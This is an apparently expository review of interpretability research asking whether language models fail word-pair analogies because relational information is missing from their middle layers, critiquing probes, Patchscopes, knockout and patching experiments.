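# Do language models fail at relational reasoning because the relation is missing from their middle and upper layers?

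## The claim and the tools used to test it

A proportional analogy is a statement of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Reasoning tests use such analogies to check whether someone can work out how two things are connected and apply that connection to a new case. An item for a language model leaves the last term open: "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". Getting the right continuation, "George Orwell", requires noticing that Jane Austen wrote *Persuasion* and then recalling who wrote *1984*. Models sometimes fail such items even when they can correctly complete "The author of 1984 is".

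Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Curious Case of Analogies* that when a model solves an analogy, information about the relation (such as "author of") is present in its middle and upper layers, roughly the second half of the network except for the last few layers. When the model fails, they reported, that information is often missing there. They wrote that failures "reflect missing relational information", which suggests that the missing information causes the failures. However, the relation may be present in a form that the experimenter's method does not detect, and even a real absence may have nothing to do with the wrong answer.

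### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models of the usual kind, called transformers, cut their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model revises these vectors in a series of layers. The revision works by addition. Write h_l for the vector at one token position after layer l, and f_l for the computation that layer l performs. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, give the rule as:

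h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The computation f_l has two main parts. An attention block brings in information from the same or earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

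This design restricts where the relation can be. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) points out that attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions, and that it never moves information backwards. The vector at "Persuasion" therefore contains nothing about Jane Austen, whose name comes later. The model can first represent "author of" at her name. From there the relation has to reach the final "to", either directly or through the tokens in between, such as "1984" or "as", which Lee and colleagues call the link. It has to get there because, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) notes, the model can produce the next token only from the vector at the final position.

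The relation also has to be present early enough, because a layer can use only what the layers below it have written into the stream. If the model looks up facts about *1984* at layer 30 and the relation doesn't arrive until layer 40, the lookup can't use it.

### Relational and attributive information

Attributive information describes one entity, for example that Jane Austen was an English novelist. Relational information describes how two entities are connected, for example that she is the author of *Persuasion*. An experimenter can easily mistake an attribute for a relation. Anyone who sees "novelist" beside the title of a novel will guess "author of", and a method for reading out the relation can produce the same answer from the attribute alone.

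### Five tools

Experimenters need access to a model's internal vectors, so most of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For word-pair analogies, Lee and colleagues used Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where the number before "B" gives the parameters in billions. The largest model Curth and colleagues used also had 14 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the model answers in a single forward pass, one run through its layers, without writing out any reasoning first. If a model first writes "Jane Austen wrote Persuasion, so I need the author of 1984", the relation is in its own text, and the model can use it to generate every later token. Findings about a single pass may therefore not apply when a model writes out its reasoning.

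A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model itself is left unchanged. For the analogy, one would collect many items with known relations, record the vector at "Austen" (or its counterpart) at a chosen layer, and fit a logistic regression that separates "author of" items from the rest. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, write such a probe as P(y = 1 | x) = σ(xW), where x is the vector, W holds a learned weight for each of its dimensions, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies new items well, the vectors for "author of" items differ from the others along some direction.

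*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why one should not conclude much more than that. A probe may memorise its training examples. One remedy, which Belinkov credits to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train a second probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. A deeper problem is that the experimenter trains the probe separately from the model, so the procedure doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the relation may be absent from the vector or may be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot separate. And because the experimenter has to choose the property in advance, a probe for "author of" could miss a broader relation that the model encodes, such as "creator of".

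**Logit lens.** The logit lens needs no training. It passes an intermediate vector straight to the model's output step, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

p_l = softmax(W_U · LN(h_l))

Here W_U is the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores, LN is the normalisation applied before it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Applying the lens to the final "to" at each layer shows where "George" overtakes the other candidates. If "George" ranks first at a layer, the vector there is already close to a state that yields the answer.

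The lens is less suited to finding the relation itself, since "author of" is not the next phrase of the sentence and the model does not have to store it as a prediction. In their survey of these methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that intermediate vectors may be organised very differently from the vectors the output step normally decodes. Failing to find the relation in a lower layer is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for the mismatch with a learned adjustment at each layer, but it estimates what the model will eventually predict. Curth and colleagues used the plain lens because they wanted to know how close each layer already was to the answer.

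*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe its own vectors in words. The experimenter runs the analogy and saves the vector at "Austen" from some layer. A second prompt gives examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ends with "Persuasion is to x". The experimenter replaces the vector at x with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the model writes "author of", the experimenter counts the relation as decoded. Lee and colleagues built their relational prompts this way.

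Nothing else from the analogy can enter the second run, so a success shows that the model can recover the relation from the saved vector with the help of the remaining layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that those layers may add information of their own. This is a particular concern here because the second prompt names *Persuasion*. Given a vector that held only "Jane Austen, English novelist", the model might supply "author of" from its general knowledge. A failure is also ambiguous, because the saved vector may not suit the prompt or the layer that receives it.

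**Attention knockout** interferes with the model's computation of the answer. At chosen layers, the experimenter replaces the attention score from the final "to" back to "Austen" with minus infinity. This makes the attention weight zero, so the final position receives nothing directly from her name at those layers. If the probability of "George" then drops sharply, the answer depends on something that travels along this route. Geva and colleagues describe knockout as a test of where information propagates rather than where it is located.

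Knockout does not identify what information it blocked. Blocking "Austen" cuts off the relation, the name and the fact that a person fills this slot, all at once. Information may also have passed through at layers below the block. To reduce this leakage, Geva and colleagues blocked neighbouring layers, nine at a time in a 48-layer model and five in a 28-layer one. On items the model already gets wrong, there is no correct answer to disrupt, so Lee and colleagues could record only whether the output changed.

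**Activation patching.** Here the experimenter overwrites a vector in one run with a vector from another run, or from another position, and measures how the answer shifts. Take a second prompt, "Persuasion is to Anne Elliot as 1984 is to". Anne Elliot is the heroine of *Persuasion*, so this prompt calls for Winston Smith, the protagonist of *1984*. The experimenter saves the vector at "Austen" from the first prompt and inserts it at "Elliot" in the second. Curth and colleagues score a swap of this kind as follows:

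recovery = max{0, (d_patched − d_b) / (d_a − d_b)}

In this example, d is the model's score for "George" minus its score for "Winston", a is the Austen run, and b is the Elliot run. A recovery of 0 means the swap restored none of the original preference for "George", and 1 means it restored all of it.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. Copying a vector from a working run into a broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the vector being replaced was necessary to maintain it. If the answer needs both the relation and the identity of *1984*, and the broken run lacks both, restoring only one leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information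 was elsewhere, which would be wrong in this case. Tests of necessity can also mislead, because backup components sometimes take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

A positive result also applies only to what differs between the two prompts. Jane Austen and Anne Elliot have different relations to the book, but Austen is also a real novelist and Elliot a fictional character, so the swap transfers those attributes along with the relation. Isolating the relation would require more pairs that keep "author of" fixed and change the author and the book.

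### Decodable, used, and responsible for the error

These tools bear on three questions that need separate evidence. Is the relation decodable, meaning that an outside reader can recover it from the model's vectors? Does the model use it to produce the answer? Does its absence cause the error? Probes, the logit lens and Patchscopes test whether the relation is decodable. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as knockout or patching.

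A probe's success or failure at decoding information does not show whether the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models trained on nested brackets, where probes recover three properties of the sequence but the model relies on only one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite case in models that count objects in images, where some vectors steer the answer although probes recover little of the count from them. Inspecting the probe more closely does not resolve the question either. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features that line up best with a probe's weights need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

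The claim that failures stem from a missing relation is causal, and comparing solved and failed items cannot establish it alone. Suppose Patchscopes recovers "author of" on most solved items but on few failed ones. Obscure books could produce that gap even if the missing relation doesn't cause the failures. If the model's vector for an obscure title is poor in general, it makes both the readout and the answer fail.

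Interventions in both directions would be better evidence. An experimenter could remove the relation from items the model solves and check whether it then makes the same kinds of mistake, and supply the relation to items it fails and check whether it then answers correctly. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring necessity as the share of performance lost when a component is disabled, and sufficiency as the share that remains when only that component is active. They also recommend checking specificity, meaning whether the effect is confined to the behaviour in question. Even if supplying the relation corrects the answers, some doubt remains, because the inserted vector may bypass a different fault.

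The word "explicit" can blur these distinctions. Lee and colleagues take high probe accuracy as a sign that information is "explicitly encoded", which makes "explicit" mean linearly readable. The word could equally mean that the model can put the information into words under Patchscopes, or that altering the information changes the answer. A relation might pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, "author of" could affect the final prediction while being encoded in a form that no linear probe can read.

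### Rival explanations

At least five explanations are available for a failed analogy, and they predict different observations on the failed items.

| Explanation | What readouts should find on failed items | What interventions should do |
|---|---|---|
| The relation never formed | No method recovers "author of" at "Austen" or any later position, at any layer | Inserting a vector that carries the relation, taken from a solved item, corrects the answer |
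| It formed but the model did not pass it on | "Author of" is readable at "Austen" and weak or absent at "as", "1984" and the final "to" | Copying the vector from "Austen" to "as" corrects the answer |
| It formed too late | "Author of" is readable, but only at higher layers than on solved items | Feeding the late vector back in at a lower layer corrects the answer |
| Another answer outweighed it at the output | The relation, and perhaps "George Orwell" as well, is readable at the final "to", while a competitor scores higher | Weakening the source of the competing answer corrects the error |
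| The absence is an artefact of the measuring method | One method finds nothing, while a different method or a better matched comparison finds the relation | Changing the apparently empty vectors still changes which relation the answer follows |

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) offers a direct test for information that is present but unused. The experimenter takes only the trials the model got wrong and trains a probe to predict the right answer from the final-layer vector. If the probe does well above chance, the right answer was still recoverable when the model gave the wrong one. The test needs care with analogies. George Orwell's authorship is among the best-known facts about *1984*, so a probe might recover his name as an attribute of the book even if the model never formed the relation "author of".

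It is hardest to distinguish a relation that never formed from one that the method missed, because the readout is blank in both cases. The case for real absence is stronger when methods with different weaknesses agree, and when the same methods find the relation on solved items of similar difficulty. Late formation and failed transfer can also look alike, since a relation that appears at "Austen" only in the upper layers may never reach the final "to" either. A model may also fail for different reasons on different items. On one item "author of" may never have formed, while on another "Jane Austen", a name already in the prompt, may simply have outscored "George Orwell".

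## Word-pair analogies: reading the relation out of correct and failed answers

Lee and colleagues filtered their test set heavily before they looked inside a model. They wanted to exclude analogies that a model could get wrong because it had never learned a fact, such as who wrote *1984*. They also wanted to exclude those it could get right without analogical reasoning, because it would write "George Orwell" after "1984" even without the analogy.

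### The test set

They started with the Wikidata part of AnalogyKB, a very large collection of entity pairs that share a relation. Wikidata is a public database of facts. They manually removed relations that allow several right answers, such as "interested in", and relations whose answers change over time, such as "head of state". They then built 50,000 analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", each from two of the remaining pairs with the same relation. In the running example, A is *Persuasion*, B is Jane Austen, C is *1984* and D is George Orwell.

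Lee and colleagues then filtered the analogies separately for each model. To check prior knowledge, they asked the model to complete "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", and kept the analogy only if it completed both correctly. To catch shortcuts, they deleted B ("Persuasion is to as 1984 is to") or the whole first pair ("1984 is to"), and discarded the analogy if the model still answered "George Orwell". Only a few per cent of the 50,000 analogies remained for any model.

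| Model | Solved | Failed | Total after filtering | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 809 | 924 | 1,733 | 47% |
| Gemma-7B | 756 | 997 | 1,753 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,478 | 1,122 | 2,600 | 57% |

The shortcut filter mostly removes items the models would have got right, so the last column doesn't measure how good they are at analogies in general. Lee and colleagues drew 500 solved and 500 failed items from each model's pool for the experiments.

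The filtering ensures that, for every failed item, the model can recall both facts when a prompt names the relation. It fails when it has to infer the relation from an example. Missing facts therefore cannot explain the error, so something must have gone wrong between the example pair and the answer.

However, this pass-or-fail filter does not make the two groups equally hard, because it treats a fact that the model barely recalls the same as one it recalls with near certainty. Lee and colleagues also do not report how the relations divide between solved and failed items. If "composer of" were more common among the failures and "author of" among the successes, some of the differences between the groups would be differences between the two relations.

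### Blocking the routes to the final position

In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the final "to" from attending to one earlier position at a time (A, B, the link "as", or C). They did this around each layer, blocking a window one fifth of the model's depth, or nine or ten layers in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. A separate check found that in all three models, D becomes readable at the final "to" mostly in the upper layers, so whatever determines the answer has to arrive by then.

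Blocking A made little difference to solved or failed items, as expected, since the relation cannot be present at A before B appears. A may still matter, because the knockout cut only the direct route from A to the final position, and by the upper layers B's representation may already contain all the information it needs from A.

Blocking B or C had a large effect in both groups, mainly in the middle and upper layers, and the effect of B came slightly earlier than that of C. This order would fit a simple account in which the relation "author of" first reaches the final position from Jane Austen, and the model then uses it to retrieve the author of *1984*. But knockout cannot rule out that B only provides the information that the answer should be a person's name, which would narrow the choice for *1984* considerably.

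The linking word "as" behaved differently in correct and failed items. On failed items, blocking it in the early to middle layers often changed the output. Lee and colleagues suggest that the information reaching "as" was already wrong, or that it was right but "as" did not pass it on.

The comparison between solved and failed items is less reliable than it looks, because the two groups are measured differently. A solved item counts as affected only if its answer stops being correct, while a failed item counts if the wording of its answer changes at all. A failed answer may also have only a narrow lead over its competitors, in which case almost any disturbance would replace it. Comparing positions within the failed group avoids the difference in measures, but the link's influence in that group still needs an explanation.

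### Putting the saved vectors into words

Lee and colleagues then used Patchscopes to find out what the vectors at these positions contain. For attributive information, they used a general description prompt that lists short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with x, the slot for the saved vector. For each entity, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and ran a program to extract the names of people, places and other entities. They counted the model's continuation as a success if it contained at least one of these names.

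The prompts for relational information begin with three example pairs. Japan and Tokyo are labelled "capital of", the theory of evolution and Charles Darwin "founder of", and peace and the olive branch "symbol of". The end of the prompt depends on where the vector comes from. One example in the appendix is "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle as Don Quixote is to", and the right answer is Miguel de Cervantes.

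| Vector saved at | End of the decoding prompt | From the model's continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle (B) | "The Sign of Four is to x" | "Arthur Conan: author of" |
| *Don Quixote* (C) | "x is to Miguel de Cervantes" | "author of Don Quixote, and so on" |
| The final "to" | "Don Quixote is x" | "Miguel de Cervantes: author of" |
| The final "to", general description prompt | "x" | "Miguel de Cervantes was a Spanish writer" |

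For the final "to", they also used a second version of the relational prompt, with D in place of C. They counted a relational readout as a success if the continuation contained the correct relation, here "author of".

Attributive information at B and C was readable on both solved and failed items. It persisted through the middle and upper layers and dropped sharply near the top of the network. Relational information followed the same course across the layers at B, and at C it stayed readable up to the upper layers. However, relational information was readable much less often on failed items than on solved ones. Lee and colleagues concluded from this contrast that relational information is a key factor in reaching the answer.

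They show the gap only as curves plotted by layer, and call it significant without giving its size or a statistical test. With 500 independent items in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points at a given layer, so a gap that is obvious in a plot is probably real. Many of the analogies may reuse the same word pairs, though, so the margin should be somewhat wider.

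The curves also compare shares of items, so a lower share means only that the method recovers the relation from fewer of the failed analogies. The relation may still be present in some of them, so the evidence is weaker than the word "missing" suggests.

### Two names in one prompt

In the first row of the table, the model wrote "Arthur Conan" before it wrote "author of". The saved vector had carried the name into a prompt that already contained *The Sign of Four*, so the second run had both members of the pair. The model could have supplied "author of" from its general knowledge.

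The problem is worse at C because the decoding prompt contains the correct answer. When the model fails to produce "Miguel de Cervantes", the experimenter still writes that name into the second prompt and asks how it relates to a vector taken from "Don Quixote". The knowledge filter guarantees that the model can connect the two.

The readings at the final "to" have a different weakness. On a solved item, the upper layers at that position already hold the answer, as the last row of the table shows. A vector that means "Cervantes", placed next to "Don Quixote", naturally yields "author of". If the model were instead about to answer "Sancho Panza", the same prompt would pair Don Quixote with his squire, and "author of" would no longer be a sensible continuation. In the upper layers, a gap between solved and failed items therefore follows almost automatically from the answers being right or wrong,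 so it cannot show why the wrong answers arose.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined whether methods like Patchscopes convey privileged information, meaning information that an experimenter can get from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Patchscopes, the model had to answer from a single internal vector. In the baseline, it received only the original text and the question. The baseline averaged 0.64 with Llama and 0.68 with Ministral, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38 and 0.27.

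These scores show that a model can do well on such a benchmark without any internal vector, but not where the answers came from when Patchscopes did succeed. To find out, Li and colleagues invented people with invented attributes and fine-tuned one copy of Llama on their biographies. When a copy without this training described the first copy's vectors, it got nothing right. They then fine-tuned the describing copy on the biographies and took the vectors from a model that was not trained on them. A faithful readout should have scored zero, but Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50, depending on the attribute.

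Lucky guesses may account for part of those scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was allowed one attempt per layer of the describing model. Even so, the two results suggest that the describing model relies heavily on its own prior knowledge. Li and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from a single vector, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. This did about as well as Patchscopes on three of the six tasks, so a vector that carries only the wording of the input would often be enough to answer the questions.

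The critique only partly applies to the analogies. Li and colleagues asked for facts about one entity, whereas Lee and colleagues asked for the relation between two. Lee and colleagues also used the same model for both runs, so the answers could not draw on a different model's knowledge. It is still unclear whether the saved vector already contained the relation or the second run worked it out from the two names.

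Lee and colleagues report no baseline without the vector, although it would be easy to run. An experimenter could replace the vector with the full text "Persuasion is to Jane Austen" and count how often the model adds "author of", separately for solved and failed items. If plain text produced the same gap between solved and failed items, the vectors would have contributed nothing to it.

Two other controls would test the vector itself. The first is to record the vector at "Jane Austen" when her name appears alone. That vector contains her name and attributes but nothing specific to *Persuasion*, so if it yields "author of" just as often, the readout doesn't depend on a relation formed in the analogy. The second is to insert the vector from "Persuasion is to Jane Austen" after "Steventon is to". Austen was born in the village of Steventon, so the two names now suggest "birthplace of". If the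 model still writes "author of", that phrase must have come from the vector.

Later work on describing activations has adopted stricter tests of this kind. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer questions about internal vectors and evaluates them on information that does not appear in the input text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often the descriptions name the wrong target, and finds such errors rare except for generic words such as "book" and "song". The equivalent test here would count how often "author of" appears when the right relation is "composer of". It would also help to check the labelled pairs in the decoding prompt, since the model could succeed on any "capital of" item by copying the label from the Japan example.

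### Relations the scoring could miss

The method may also miss relations that are present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that, in a similar technique, a describing model can produce a close associate of the right word instead of the word itself. "Writer of" and "wrote" would both show that the model had found the relation between Austen and *Persuasion*, but neither contains "author of". Lee and colleagues do not say whether they accepted such variants.

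Some pairs have more than one true relation. Another example in their appendix pairs *Avatar 3* with James Cameron, and the expected answer is "director of", but Cameron also wrote and produced the film. Das and Balke built a benchmark around this overlap in *From Prototypical to Relational*, using pairs from the same two sources, Wikidata and AnalogyKB. The manual filter addresses a different problem by removing relations that allow several answers. "Director of" has one answer for *Avatar 3*, even though the pair has several relations.

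This could produce the gap even if no relation is missing. Suppose a model reads the Cameron pair as "producer of" and then names the producer of the next film instead of its director. The answer is wrong, and the readout counts the relation as missing because "director of" does not appear. But the model did form and apply a relation, just not the expected one. A list of what the model wrote in place of the correct relation would distinguish a different relation from a missing one, but Lee and colleagues do not give one.

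### Hard pairs

The decoding prompt contains the partner entity for both solved and failed items, so its presence alone cannot explain why readouts succeed more often on solved items. Either the vectors or the word pairs must also differ between the two groups.

The gap at B can arise only because some first pairs are more common among the failures. Attention runs only backward, so the vector at "Doyle" is the same whether the analogy goes on to *Don Quixote* or to *1984*. The decoding prompt is also the same, and Lee and colleagues always took the model's top-ranked continuation, which removes randomness. When the same first pair opens a solved analogy and a failed one, the readout at B is therefore identical in both.

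The model might represent the relation in those pairs weakly, as Lee and colleagues suggest. The pairs might also be obscure, or have names that break into many tokens. For example, one composer item in the appendix has "Fugue in G minor, 'Little', BWV 578" as one of its four entities.

A similar confusion arises when researchers try to predict from a model's internal states whether it will solve a problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, studied such predictions for mathematical reasoning. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Bulut splits it in two:

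AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here "within" compares a success and a failure on the same problem, "between" compares them across different problems, and λ is the proportion of comparisons that are within the same problem. A measure that reflects only a problem's difficulty gives every attempt at it the same score, so its within value is exactly 0.5, but its pooled value can still be high. Bulut reconstructed a published result in which a probe appeared to predict success from the first few tokens of a solution. After four tokens, the pooled score was 0.849, but the score within problems was 0.496.

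The formula applies to the readout at B if each first pair is treated as a problem. The readout has the same value for every analogy that begins with a given pair, so its within value is 0.5 by construction, and it can predict success only through differences between first pairs.

This does not refute Lee and colleagues. An analogy may fail because the model represents the relation weakly after reading the first pair, but the readout at B cannot distinguish this from general difficulty.

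The vector at C allows a better comparison because it comes after the first pair, so it can differ between two analogies that end in the same way. One could take all the items that end with *1984* and Orwell and separate those the model solved from those it failed. Every decoding prompt in this set would end "x is to George Orwell". The text and the difficulty of recalling who wrote *1984* would both be constant, so any remaining gap between solved and failed items would have to come from the vectors. The first pairs would still vary, but they could affect the readout only through what they had passed on to C, which is what the experiment is meant to measure. Lee and colleagues built their analogies by recombining pairs, so their data may already contain enough items for this analysis.

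The analysis could turn out either way. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, so an effect can survive a control for difficulty.

### A general signal of error

Even if the vectors at C differed, the missing relation might be one symptom of a broader problem. Models seem to contain a fairly general signal of whether an answer will be right, and it appears at similar depths.

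Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such a signal in six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the vector at the last token of a trivia question, before the model had generated anything. Then they averaged the vectors for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted:

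w = μ_true − μ_false

A new question scores high if its vector points along w. The scores predicted success on trivia and on separate sets of questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. On those sets they did better than predictors that used only the text of the question, so surface features of the wording do not fully explain the result. Prediction was poor in the early layers, then improved and levelled off around the middle of the network. It did not extend to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

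*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector that scores a candidate answer from the path its vectors take through the layers. After training on a single reasoning benchmark, the detector also identified correct factual statements on four benchmarks not used in training. With Llama-3.1-8B it was right on 52 to 70 per cent of the items, against 39 to 58 per cent for an earlier detector that uses only the changes between layers. It also outperformed the trained alternatives on Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models in the analogy study. For reasoning, vectors from the middle third of the network worked best. The paper concludes that the signal reflects correctness in general more than any particular kind of reasoning.

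A sceptic could therefore argue that "author of" is missing because the model is failing, rather than the reverse. On this view, when a model is about to fail, its vectors in the middle layers differ in some general way that may make them harder to put into words, and the name of the relation is one of the details that gets lost.

Neither study shows that this happens in analogies. The 2026 detector reads vectors at candidate answers that the experimenter supplies, whereas Lee and colleagues read them at positions before the model's answer. On three of the four factual benchmarks, the model's own probabilities identified the correct statement more often than the detector did, so the detector's signal is far from complete. The direction found by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues may reflect familiarity with a fact, since it also tracks when models answer "I don't know". In the analogies, the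 knowledge filter has already removed facts that the model cannot recall.

The best argument against the sceptic is that attributive information persisted. If failed analogies had generally degraded vectors, descriptions of Jane Austen or *1984* should have been degraded too. But the attributive score is much less strict than the relational score. It needs only one match from a long list of related names drawn from a hundred Wikipedia paragraphs, while the relational score requires one particular relation. A moderate loss of quality could therefore lower the relational score while leaving the attributive score near its maximum.

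A fairer comparison would use an attribute as specific as the relation, such as Austen's nationality. If the model could still name her nationality on failed items but could no longer name the relation "author of", it would be hard to attribute the failures to a general degradation.

### What supports the claim

Independent work makes it plausible that the middle layers hold relations. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained linear probes on synonyms, antonyms and category relations (a dog is an animal) in several models and found most of the signal in the middle layers. A probe does not place a second name next to the vector, so the objection to the decoding prompt does not apply to this result. However, these are relations between word meanings, and the experiment did not compare solved with failed analogies.

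*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that certain patterns across layers that accompany analogical reasoning in small trained models also appear in large pretrained models. It states that its explanation needs stronger causal tests.

Lee and colleagues published their study in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, and it does not appear to have been replicated. *Matching Object or Relation?* (October 2026), a paper on models that process images and text, still describes studies of analogical reasoning in deep networks as comparatively scarce. The evidence for the gap therefore comes from one group's plots, for three models of at most 14 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024.

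An intervention from the same study provides better evidence that the relation matters. When Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair of a failed analogy with one from a solved analogy, some of the answers became correct. Only a new first pair can change the vector at B, so this experiment directly changes what the readout could only compare between groups.

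## Word-pair analogies: repairing failed answers from inside the model

In their first repair experiment, a pair swap, Lee and colleagues replaced the opening pair of a failed analogy with one picked at random from solved analogies with the same relation. For example, if a model fails "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to" but solves "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle as Don Quixote is to", the swap can give "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle as 1984 is to". To have enough pairs to choose from, they used only three relations: "official language of", "author of" and "composer of".

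Where the model still failed, they tried a link copy. They saved the vector at the second entity, now Conan Doyle, and wrote it over the vector at the link, "as". They tested every combination of source layer at the second entity and destination layer at the link, and reported the one that corrected the most answers. Their description suggests they made the copy in prompts that already had the new pair, although they don't say so outright.

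| Model | Corrected by the pair swap | Corrected by the link copy (share of the rest) | Corrected in total | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% | 44.7% |

The two repair rates have different bases, so they can't simply be added. For Gemma, the swap left 61.6 per cent of the failures, and the copy corrected 38.1 per cent of those:

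38.4 + 0.381 × 61.6 = 61.9

The copy therefore repaired about 23.5 per cent of Gemma's original failures, and 38.1 per cent resisted both repairs.

### Encoding a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues attribute the successful swaps to poor encoding: the model had not extracted enough from the original first pair. They attribute the successful copies to poor application: the model had extracted the relation, but the link did not carry it forward. They conclude that encoding a relation and applying it are both bottlenecks. By contrast, according to the psychological research they cite, people struggle mainly to find the relation, and transfer it fairly easily once they have found it.

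The link copy qualifies Lee and colleagues' claim that failures reflect missing relational information. The copied vector comes from the same prompt, so whenever the copy works, the model had already computed enough at Conan Doyle's name to produce "George Orwell". The relation may therefore have been missing only from the later positions. In the abstract, they report both findings and say that such copying helps "to a certain extent".

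Lee and colleagues tried the copy only on the failures that the swap had not fixed, so an item that either repair alone would have fixed counts as an encoding failure. Gemma's 38.4 and 23.5 per cent are therefore not the shares of failures due to encoding and to application. Running the copy first, on the original prompts, would be more informative. If copying the vector at "Jane Austen" into "as" produced "George Orwell", the original pair must have been encoded well enough.

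### Why early layers of the link work best

The copy worked mainly when the vector came from a layer no higher than the middle of the network and was inserted into an early layer of the link. The destination is easier to explain than the source, because only higher layers can use a vector written into "as". In the 48-layer Qwen model, inserting a vector after layer 5 leaves 43 layers that can use it at "1984" and the final "to", whereas inserting it after layer 40 leaves eight. Lee and colleagues likewise suggest that the inserted vector has to pass through several layers before the model can use it.

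Research on simpler prompts supports this timing. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied vectors between the final positions of prompts, such as one asking for France's capital and one asking for its language. In Llama-3-8B, a change of relation began to control the answer reliably at layer 10 of 32, and a change of country at layer 20. Across four models, the relation came first by 10 to 16 layers. If analogies follow the same order, a relation that enters the link late will miss the stage at which the model settles on an answer. However, Agarwal's prompts state the relation in words, and a model that has to infer it may need more layers.

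Lee and colleagues point out that both relational and attributive information has formed at the second entity by the middle layers. This does not explain why higher source layers, where the relation is still readable, work less well. Perhaps their vectors are organised for predicting the next token, and early layers cannot process them.

"Up to the middle" also includes very low layers, where the vector at "Doyle" encodes little more than the word itself. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which uses patching to study conflicts over word meaning, notes that patching early comes close to replacing the input. Copying the vector from a very low layer would therefore be similar to giving the model the prompt "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle Doyle 1984 is to". If such copies worked as well as those from the middle layers, the relation could hardly be responsible, because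 the vector would not yet contain information about the book's title. Lee and colleagues show the layer results only as a heat map, without figures for individual layers.

### Sufficiency and cause

A repair shows that the added information was enough to produce the right answer. For these analogies, the knowledge filter made it almost certain that supplying the relation in some form would be enough, because a direct prompt such as "The author of 1984 is" corrects every failure. The prompt works whether the relation never formed or it formed but "Jane Austen" outscored "George Orwell".

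To establish the cause of the failures, researchers would also need to run the reverse experiment. They could put first pairs from failed analogies into solved ones, or overwrite the link in a solved analogy with a vector that lacks the relation. Lee and colleagues report neither test. Such a test may understate the effect, since Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70 per cent of what researchers had removed.

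The two directions can give very different results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that they differ by an interaction term, which measures how far the effect of one component depends on the state of the rest of the model. With Y for the score of the right answer, the term is:

interaction = Y(solved run) − Y(failed run with the solved vector) − Y(solved run with the failed vector) + Y(failed run)

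If the answer requires both the relation and the identity of *1984*, and the failed run lacks both, Y is 1 in the solved run and 0 in the other three. Restoring the relation in the failed run then has an effect of 0, removing it from the solved run has an effect of 1, and the interaction is 1. An item like this would be among the 38 per cent of Gemma's failures that neither repair corrected, even though the relation was missing. Those failures are therefore not evidence against the claim.

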